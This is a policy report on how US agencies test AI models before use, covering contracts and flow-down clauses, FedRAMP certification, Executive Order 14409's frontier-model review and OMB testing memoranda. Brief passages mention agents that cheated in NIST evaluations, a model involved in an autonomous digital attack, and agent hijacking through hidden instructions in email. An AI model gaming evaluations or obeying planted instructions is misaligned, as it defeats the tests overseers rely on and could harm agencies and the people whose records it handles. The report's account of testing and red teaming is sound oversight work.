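# Testing AI models before government use, and passing the requirements to suppliers

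## How governments buy AI and when they can test it

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI model, or a product built on one, before anyone uses it. A government agency wants to know whether the model gives correct answers, resists misuse and keeps data safe in the job it will do. Testing also depends on contracts, because governments seldom train the models they use. They buy from a company that buys from other companies, so an agency that wants a model tested or secured often needs the cooperation of a firm it has no contract with.

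Most of the products this report covers are built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some products are agents, which carry out a task over several steps by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or changing records. The buyers range from defence ministries to local councils. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 1,000 state contracts for AI in California, Florida and Utah alone.

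### The supply chain and the contract

Four kinds of company are typically involved in getting an AI model to the officials who use it. A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. A cloud host runs it on its servers. An integrator connects it to the agency's documents or databases and writes the standing instructions that shape its answers. The prime contractor holds the contract with the agency and sells it the finished product. One company can fill several of these roles, and the US General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, uses four legal roles of its own in its clause for language models. Sometimes the government does part of the work itself. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a plan to bring ChatGPT to military users through GenAI.mil, a US Department of Defense platform.

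Nobody in such a chain has all the information about the system. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found, but may not know that a benefits office is using it. The integrator knows the model's instructions and data connections. The agency knows the task and the consequences of a wrong answer.

Subcontractors on US federal contracts have no direct contractual relationship ("privity of contract") with the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Protections for Subcontractors on Federal Prime Contracts* (2015) explains. An official who finds a breach of the rules in the supply chain can therefore enforce compliance only against the prime contractor, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra.

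The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, a term in the government's contract that the prime contractor must repeat in its agreements with suppliers. If an agency wants notice of any security breach within three days, it writes that duty into the prime contract. The prime contractor then writes it into its agreement with the integrator, and the integrator writes it into its agreement with the developer. If the developer does not report a breach, the agency has a claim only against the prime contractor, which has a claim against the integrator, which has a claim against the developer. A prime contractor that forgot to pass the clause on still owes the agency notice, but cannot hold its supplier to the same duty.

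The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for US federal purchases, defines subcontractors to include both the prime contractor's suppliers and the companies that supply them in turn (quoted in Rizzo and Dixon, 2024, *Mandatory FAR Flow Down Clauses and Best Practices*). But not every clause applies to all of them. An American Bar Association guide, based on the rules as of November 2018, separates mandatory flow-down clauses from those it only recommends. According to the guide, the mandatory clauses bind all first-tier subcontracts but only sometimes lower tiers. They may therefore not apply to a developer two or three contracts away from the agency.

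Prime contractors also face limits on what they may pass down to suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *Be Careful What You Wish For* describes a final rule for defence contracts under which the contractor "shall not" impose federal clauses on suppliers of commercial products and services, at any tier, beyond those that the regulations list or expressly make mandatory. Such a rule is meant to spare ordinary commercial firms government paperwork. Because developers sell most AI models commercially, a new testing duty for them generally has to come from the regulations, since a prime contractor cannot add the government's clause on its own initiative.

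Parts of this framework were under revision in 2026. Wakeman (2026), in *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules*, reported the first proposed rules of a FAR rewrite in June. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* describes a second batch of proposed rules, which includes Part 44, on subcontracting.

A flow-down clause can only pass on what the first contract contains, which is often little. In the state contracts that the Federation of American Scientists examined, 77% of provisions were standard boilerplate. Provisions on transparency made up 5.3%, on cybersecurity 3.0%, and on fairness and accountability 2.4%. A single well-drafted clause might do more than these figures suggest, because they are shares of provisions rather than of contracts. Still, some of the contracts run for a decade or more, and states often adopt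 terms that another state has negotiated, so an omission in one contract can last for years and spread to other states.

### When testing can happen

Governments can first test a model before its public release, while the developer still controls all access. Outsiders can test it at this stage only if the developer gives them access, either by agreement or because the law requires it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 after a review by the Trump administration. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) called it the first US frontier model to clear a government access process. Testing before release can show what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping with cyberattacks, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. The developer can still fix any problems the testers find. But the testers are usually specialists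 from a central body, and they cannot know which agencies will later buy the model or what data those agencies will connect to it.

An agency has the most leverage before it awards a contract, while several suppliers are competing for it. It can ask bidders for test results, run a trial on its own examples, or compare two products side by side. Many agencies do little of this. According to the Federation of American Scientists, standard procurement weighs cost, the vendor's qualifications and compliance with existing regulations, and agencies may never ask about bias testing or how a model reaches its decisions. Winning a contract also doesn't prove that a product has passed a security check. Edwards (2026) reported in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* that the US Department of Veterans Affairs told vendors in July 2026 that they could win its cloud contracts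 without an existing security certification.

After the integrator has assembled the product and before staff begin to use it, the agency can test the version of the model it will run, with the instructions, data and users it will have in practice. This is the only stage at which the agency can learn whether the product does the job. Armed forces divide testing at this stage into developmental testing, which checks the product against a specification, and operational testing, which has real users try it in realistic conditions. The agency may still lack access to the model's inner workings or training data, so it can often find that something fails but not why.

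Earlier test results no longer fully apply when the developer replaces the model, the integrator rewrites the instructions, or the agency connects another database. The agency learns of a supplier's change when the supplier tells it or when the answers start to look different. An agency that kept its test cases can run them again and compare the results, while one that relied on the supplier's results has to ask for new ones.

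### Testing a model, a system and an agent

Three government offices could use the same language model in different ways. Staff in a press office might paste public reports into a chat window and ask for summaries. A benefits office might connect the model to its rulebook and claimants' files so that caseworkers can ask it whether a person qualifies. A payments office might let it read incoming email and change suppliers' bank details.

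Testing the model alone produces the same result for all three. Evaluators commonly compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The document is a call for comments on draft voluntary guidance, and it closed in March 2026. A model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training, so a high score can reflect memory. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that uses blind test data for this reason, beginning with models that handle images as well as text.

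In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, defines it as adversarial probing to identify vulnerabilities. A benchmark measures average performance on known tasks, while a red team looks for failures those tasks don't cover. If the red team finds none, the system may be robust, or the team may have been unlucky or short of time.

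For the press office, a good benchmark score in summarising plus some trials by staff may be enough, since a person reads every summary and can check it against the source. The benefits office needs a test of the whole system. The test should check whether the product finds the current rule or last year's, whether a caseworker can see files that belong to another region, and what happens with a claimant whose circumstances fit no standard category. The model's score can't show any of this, because the results depend on the documents, instructions and access settings around the model. NIST (2026) takes this view in its TEVV-Athlon framework, published in August, which evaluators are meant to adapt to each application. An earlier NIST programme, ARIA, combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers across varied real-world conditions, according to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to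 Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

In the payments office, the model now acts as an agent, so the test has to examine what it does as well as what it writes. An agent can write a perfect reply to a supplier and still change the wrong account. NAAIMES lists three further issues in testing agents: reliability, the design of the scaffolding (the software that gives the model its tools and keeps it going from step to step), and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed environment used for the test).

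Reliability is the easiest one to underrate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes a twenty-step task without error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on this problem as directly relevant to NIST's benchmark guidance.

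Permissions matter just as much. An agent that can only read supplier records can do far less harm than one that can change them, even if both use the same model. An attacker might also email the office hidden instructions in the hope that the agent will obey them, which is known as agent hijacking. A test that doesn't include an inbox would not reveal this weakness. Test results also depend on what the agent is allowed to do. After finding that agents sometimes cheated in its evaluations, the NIST centre that tests frontier models advised evaluators to standardise the tools and restrictions for each benchmark.

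So evidence about the model applies unevenly to the other offices. If the model cannot read a table correctly, all three have reason for concern, but even if it reads tables well, the benefits tool or the payments agent could still fail in many other ways.

### What a security authorization checks

US federal agencies must issue an authorization to operate before they use a system. This is an official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running the system on government networks. For cloud services, which include most commercial AI products, agencies draw on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The program dates from 2011 and evaluates services against a common baseline of security controls, according to *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, a policy memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB). It is meant to let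 many agencies reuse a single assessment.

The provider documents its security, an outside assessor checks it, and FedRAMP certifies the service. An official at each agency then reviews the material and decides whether to accept the risk for that agency. People inside and outside government often mistook FedRAMP's approval for a government-wide acceptance of the risk. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* gives this confusion as a reason for replacing the term "FedRAMP authorization" with "FedRAMP certification". The new rules took effect on July 4, 2026, and enforcement will begin after January 1, 2027. They also replace the low, moderate and high levels with four classes, A to D, with A as a new entry level.

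Under FedRAMP's faster process, called 20x, assessors look at the measures listed in *Key Security Indicators* (2026). These include whether each user can reach only the resources they need, and whether the provider keeps tamper-resistant logs, tests its ability to recover from incidents, and monitors third-party software for vulnerabilities. These checks are worth having because a careless host could expose every claimant's file, however good the model. But a benefits tool could satisfy them and still invent an eligibility rule, since that error involves no intruder and no lost data.

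The January 2024 draft of FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024) says the process considers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality". Agencies have to evaluate that themselves. The final version also left that evaluation to agencies, IoT World Today reported. When FedRAMP (2025) began to fast-track AI chat services in August 2025, its criteria included single sign-on, access control, separation of customers' data and demand from large agencies, but none concerned the accuracy of the answers.

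The process has a weakness even as a security check, because the companies being assessed pay their assessors. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) highlights this conflict of interest.

AI companies are nonetheless moving through FedRAMP quickly. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the search company Perplexity became the first to earn a full 20x certification in Class C, roughly the old moderate level. ChatGPT held a pilot certification in Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government held one in Class B. Nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process.

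Certification applies to a service, and the model inside the service can change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by their effect on security. A new AI capability that affects federal data differently, for instance by training on it, counts as "transformative", and the provider must announce its plans at least 30 business days before starting. Adding a model to an approved AI service, without exposing federal data to new services, counts as "adaptive". The provider must verify that existing functions and security settings still work, and notify agencies within 10 business days of finishing. Swapping one managed database for a similar one is also "adaptive". Treating these changes alike is reasonable for security, since the data stays where it was, but less so for a caseworker who uses the service, because a new model can answer the same question differently.

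These rules already apply to services seeking a new 20x certification and will apply to existing certifications from January 1, 2027, with grace periods. Most changes don't need the government's advance approval, and FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* leaves it to agency officials to account for the risk when they authorize a service.

GPT-5.6 entered government this way. According to Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, its models became available for government work in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization, weeks after one of them had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. The government had reviewed the model before its public release, and FedRAMP had assessed the service around it, but neither check tested the new model in a particular agency's work. Notice of a model change may arrive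 ten business days afterward, which is too late for such a test, so an agency that wants to try a new model before its staff use it needs a contract that gives it the time and access to do so.

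## US government testing of frontier models before release

Pre-release testing of AI models in the United States is voluntary and is arranged between developers and the executive branch. No federal law required OpenAI, for example, to let the government review GPT-5.6 before its public release in July 2026. A small centre in the Commerce Department has tested models under voluntary arrangements since the Biden administration. In June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, the main role in testing models' hacking abilities.

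### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute made its first agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. Access after release is useful because people keep finding new ways to misuse a model. But the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and they did not cover the other frontier developers.

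The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the testing continued. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements on "national security testing" with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to a NIST announcement cited in a letter to the White House from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that CAISI had to take down its announcement of new agreements shortly after posting it, while the White House worked on an executive order on AI.

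The centre has published some of its methods and results. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering hacking, biology and software development. The centre later published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, work on agent hijacking, and advice on agents that cheat in evaluations. An agency can apply a published method to its own product, even if it will never buy the model originally tested, so buyers as well as researchers lost a useful source when the centre later stopped publishing.

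### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reported that concern about Anthropic's Mythos model triggered the order Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Anthropic had held Mythos back from the public because it could expose vulnerabilities in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. Trump nearly issued an earlier version of the order in May, with a 90-day review window. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* says he pulled that draft over concerns that such a long review would make American labs less competitive with China. Technology companies had pushed for a 14-day window, and the signed order allows up to 30 days.

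Section 3 of the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the testing of frontier models. It gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, to set up the new process: the Treasury, the Department of Defense (acting through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA, which defends civilian networks). They had to consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI was the body with experience of testing models before release.

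The process begins with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The departments must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no score, list of skills or amount of computing power from which a developer could work out the threshold. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. None of those consulted has a veto. It is unclear whether the determination covers the threshold, the decision on each model, or both, because the sentence that gives the director this power follows one about setting the threshold.

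Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select those partners. The Congressional Research Service takes "trusted partners" to mean organisations such as critical infrastructure companies.

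Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as press reports often say. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to banks and power companies on October 1. The government's access could start on September 1, and the general public might get the model in November, or never. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered one week would still meet the order's terms.

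Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Section 3 gives the NSA no power to stop a model's release, even if the agency finds that the model can break into well-defended networks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Developers have reason to hesitate because taking part could expose them to probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. The service also warns that federal systems holding these details could become a target for attackers.

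It is less certain how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order does not specify any consequences for staying out, which could leave agencies room to create incentives for joining. The administration has also used stronger means. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators asked the administration for an unclassified answer within 30 days describing the public process and standards by which it decides that a model is risky enough to restrict. A developer that knows the government can act against it by other routes may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

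### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The administration met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and a White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete. Officials presented it to industry staff the next day. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, so the companies meant to follow it have essentially been relying on memory.

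Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. This is vaguer than the order, which calls for a measured threshold of cyber capability. The NSA may be able to use the classified threshold to decide which models are covered, but the threshold is little help to a company deciding whether to come forward. One person told Axios in September that the government in effect expects developers to know when they are making a new frontier model.

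The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download and run, and it expressly places no restriction on them after release. Restricting them then would be hard because nobody can recall the copies. That is also an argument for reviewing them before release, when the developer can still hold a dangerous model back. On August 4, administration officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* for the Daily Signal.

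During a review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. Results from a late version are more likely to hold for the released product, but the developer has less time to fix any problems the testers find.

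People in the industry told Axios that, by September, they still did not know how a company should start a review, who would see its model or how the government would define a covered model. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that advanced models cause before their release. A White House official replied that the administration was still working with industry on implementation. Companies may have had less to guess about the evaluations themselves, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported before the August meeting that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

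The order did not classify the framework, and many observers had expected to read it. The White House official who spoke to Axios on August 3 said that a document being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework includes, where the thresholds lie, or who the trusted partners are.

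Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the free-market right, to Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it, but complained that a rulebook known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could entrench the biggest labs' models. The White House had not published the framework a day later, CBS News (2026) reported, and does not appear to have done so since.

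On September 29, Trump published a White House accord containing voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed it. The administration has not explained how it will monitor whether the companies keep the commitments.

### CAISSI and the White House

While the new process took shape, the Commerce Department's centre lost two directors. It hired the first in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director since then. The administration renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for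 AI in general.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the technology news site The Information on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Reuters also said CAISSI had a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems, so the centre was evidently still part of the process, although the order did not mention it.

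The Associated Press reported on November 8 that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's reports on how safely AI systems performed had suddenly stopped. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the White House arrangement was informal. Their account fits the earlier one from The Information, which relied partly on a White House official. Neither account names the officials who described the change in the reporting line, but there is good reason to believe it happened.

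Critics told the Associated Press that they feared political interference, with findings altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. Others argued that moving the centre closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about CAISSI, but in a statement it pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from a council of science advisers.

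Neither side can prove its case while the centre publishes nothing. If it still issued reports, outside researchers and agencies thinking of buying a released model could repeat its tests on that model and see whether its findings had become less critical after the move.

### The dispute over independent assessors

The order gives the NSA's director a job that other testing schemes often divide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the standing and expertise to catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed some kind of attack, for instance, the people who designed it would also decide that a model was below the threshold. The order requires consultation, which offers some protection, but the officials consulted belong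 to the same administration, and the National Cyber Director now also helps to manage CAISSI.

The federation proposes that the Department of Defense use federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, work for the government under long-term sponsorship. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. They already have secure facilities and technical staff. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP.

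The federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost, which matters when the whole review may last no more than 30 days. The proposed assessor would also be more independent of developers than of the NSA. The centers the proposal names work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, and already work with the agencies that run the benchmark. Such an assessor could catch technical errors but might be slower to challenge a decision its sponsor cared about.

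A second proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would use private auditors. It calls for a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Because developers would pay for audits without choosing the auditor, this would ease the conflict of interest found in FedRAMP's assessments. But it would need a new federal body and a supply of qualified auditors, so it could take much longer to set up than a scheme that uses existing research centers.

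Private assessment may be unnecessary while there are so few developers to assess. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different proposal that would make CAISI evaluations mandatory, counted roughly five frontier labs and suggested that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. It also warned that if developers can release a model when the review deadline passes, even if the evaluators haven't finished, the review is only as strong as the evaluators' staff and tools. This warning applies to any review with a time limit, and CAISI's budget makes it a practical concern, though the NSA has its own resources.

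Supporters of the order put more weight on speed. The Council on Foreign Relations describes it as an attempt to create a window of opportunity for cybersecurity. Defenders get a powerful model before their adversaries do, and can use it to find and repair flaws in their systems. A long review would give competitors, including Chinese developers, time to release a similar model, and using an outside assessor could make the review longer.

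There are also good reasons to keep the tests secret. Publishing a detailed list of attacks could show adversaries what American intelligence knows, and developers could train their models on published test questions. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Brianna Rosen counts the classified benchmarks among the order's important steps toward managing frontier risks more systematically.

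These reasons apply much less to the procedure around the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the red-teaming benchmarks classified while publishing a measure of computing power or capability that triggers a review. A developer would know whether its model needed a review without learning how the NSA would test it. Export controls on computer hardware already work in a similar way, with public limits on figures such as processor speed. A company might design a model to stay just under the public limit, so officials would have to revise the limit often. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners, as the Federation of American Scientists also recommends, seems easier still, because the qualifications for a bank or a hospital contain no attack methods.

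### What an agency can take from the tests

The federal tests measure what a model could do if someone misused it, so an agency can't rely on them to learn how the model will perform in its own work. Suppose the NSA finds that the model behind a benefits office's rule-lookup tool is above the threshold. The office would learn that the model is exceptionally good at some kinds of hacking, but not how well the tool will handle claims.

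The finding would be more useful to a payments office whose agent can change bank details. An attacker who hijacked the agent could do more damage if the model had strong hacking skills, so the office might restrict the agent's permissions or isolate it from other systems. The office would still have to test separately how well the model resists hijacking, because a score for carrying out attacks doesn't measure that.

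An agency may never learn the result of an assessment, because the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention the agencies that buy from developers. If an agency does not hear that a model was designated, it cannot tell whether the model scored below the threshold, the developer declined to submit it, or it was an open model outside the framework. The agency can ask bidders whether the government reviewed their model, which version it reviewed and what changed afterwards, although classification may prevent a full answer.

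A covered designation does not count against a purchase. Section 2 of the order, on defending government systems, directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Some agencies will want these models for the same skill at finding vulnerabilities that makes the government cautious about them.

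The order does not make purchases depend on the review, and no later rule appears to do so. The closest is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued three days after the order. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the memorandum directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies would need tests to show that a system has those qualities, but the service does not describe any requirement that the system first go through the section 3 process. Proposals in Congress would make testing compulsory. One bill, H.R. 6356, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, but it had not passed when the service published its analysis in July 2026.

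The government could create the link as a customer, by preferring reviewed models in federal contracts. Section 3(c) bars the use of the section to license the development or release of models, but such a preference would regulate neither. Arnold & Porter thinks the order may leave room for this kind of incentive. The preference would give developers a commercial reason to submit their models, though a review limited to cyber capabilities could not replace an agency's own trial.

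## Testing rules for US civilian agencies

US civilian agencies must test an AI product themselves before they rely on it for serious decisions about people. Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office (OMB), set this requirement in memoranda in 2025. The memoranda bind agencies rather than suppliers, so a developer has to cooperate with an agency's test only if a contract requires it.

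### The three memoranda

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, covers AI that agencies use, whether they built or bought it. Vought issued it on April 3, 2025, to replace a Biden administration memorandum. It applies across the executive branch, including to independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but not to AI inside national security systems. Its definition of AI includes fully autonomous systems, so it covers agents. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. By April 3, 2026, agencies had to either document that each high-impact use followed those rules or safely stop using the AI.

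M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), has the same date and covers purchases. It applies to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date. Agencies must test the products on offer before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must then let the agency keep testing, for example every quarter. The agency must use test data it has defined in its own evaluations. The data should resemble what the system will process in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. The vendor must give the agency enough time and access to finish its evaluations. An agency may let the vendor run the tests, but it must supervise them closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough to reproduce.

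A benefits office could use these terms to try a new model before its caseworkers depend on it, an opportunity FedRAMP's notice rules don't guarantee. But the terms that would help most are optional. M-25-22 only encourages agencies to require that vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or that they restore the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies need only consider requiring notice of new features. The memorandum also excludes common commercial products in which AI plays a minor part, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

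*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), or M-26-04, followed on December 11, 2025. It carries out Trump's order on "woke AI" and applies to nearly every language model an agency buys, for any use. It does not cover national security systems or models under a free open-source licence. Its first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its second, ideological neutrality, bars the developer from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies had to put the principles into new solicitations at once and update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter on the principles in May. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

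An agency can comply with M-26-04 without testing anything. It must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Model cards often include benchmark scores, but OMB has set no score at which a model counts as truthful or neutral. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the vendor's own bias tests. In one common type, testers give the model paired prompts, such as requests to defend a tax cut and a tax rise, and compare the answers. An agency that buys through a reseller may not get these results, because the developer has to be willing to share them. GSA's contract terms for AI turn the principles into contractual duties. The terms were due to take effect on October 19, 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

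OMB does not appear to have amended any of the three memoranda in 2026. On September 29 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so later documents may describe the same rules in different words. Other agencies' views on what counts as high-impact and who can grant exceptions did more to change how the rules work in practice.

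### Which uses count as high-impact

M-25-21 lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume are high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding claims for benefits. A use can still be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who must give the explanation to OMB on request.

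The phrase "a principal basis" is open to interpretation. A tool that recommends denying a claim probably qualifies, but one that only finds the relevant pages in a medical file might not. An examiner could still reach the wrong decision if that tool missed a page.

The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, used that leeway in August 2026. It advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants, or supports quality checks before a job offer, probably isn't high-impact, as Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list, so this reading depends on people weighing the applications themselves. A recruiter with 2,000 applications and an AI-ranked list may read only the top of the list, in which case the ranking has decided the outcome for most applicants, even though a person chose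 whom to hire.

### The minimum practices

Once a use counts as high-impact, the agency must follow seven practices, the first of which is pre-deployment testing. Under M-25-21, the agency must develop tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes and prepare a plan for reducing the risks. OMB has not prescribed a number of test cases or a level of accuracy.

An agency that cannot see the source code, the model or its data still has to test. Most agencies that buy a commercial language model will be in this position. They can query the service and observe the outputs, or give evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. Querying is better where possible, because M-25-22 advises agencies to keep evaluation data from the vendor, which could train its next model on the test cases. An agency that has to hand over some cases can hold others back for its own check.

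The second practice is an impact assessment, which the agency must finish before deployment. It covers the AI's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment for gaps. The reviewer cannot block the deployment, but an official must read the reviewer's comments before signing to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to have the person accountable for the programme's results sign. That person will have to answer for a failure, but may also be the one who wanted the AI.

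The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors have difficulty working out when in a purchase to do the risk and impact assessments. An assessment before the award has to rely largely on what bidders disclose, but an agency that waits until after the award has less bargaining power.

After deployment, the agency must monitor the AI through testing and, where feasible, periodic human review. This monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, the data or how people use it. The agency must also train the staff who operate the AI and provide human oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.

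People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. An agency can use its existing appeals process for this. The last practice is to take feedback from users and the public. None of the seven practices requires the agency to tell people that AI contributed to a decision. A claimant could appeal a denial without knowing that a model misread a medical record, and so might not challenge the error.

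Pilots are exempt from these practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. M-25-21 sets no limit on the number of people or months, so a pilot of a benefits tool could affect many real claims before the full rules apply.

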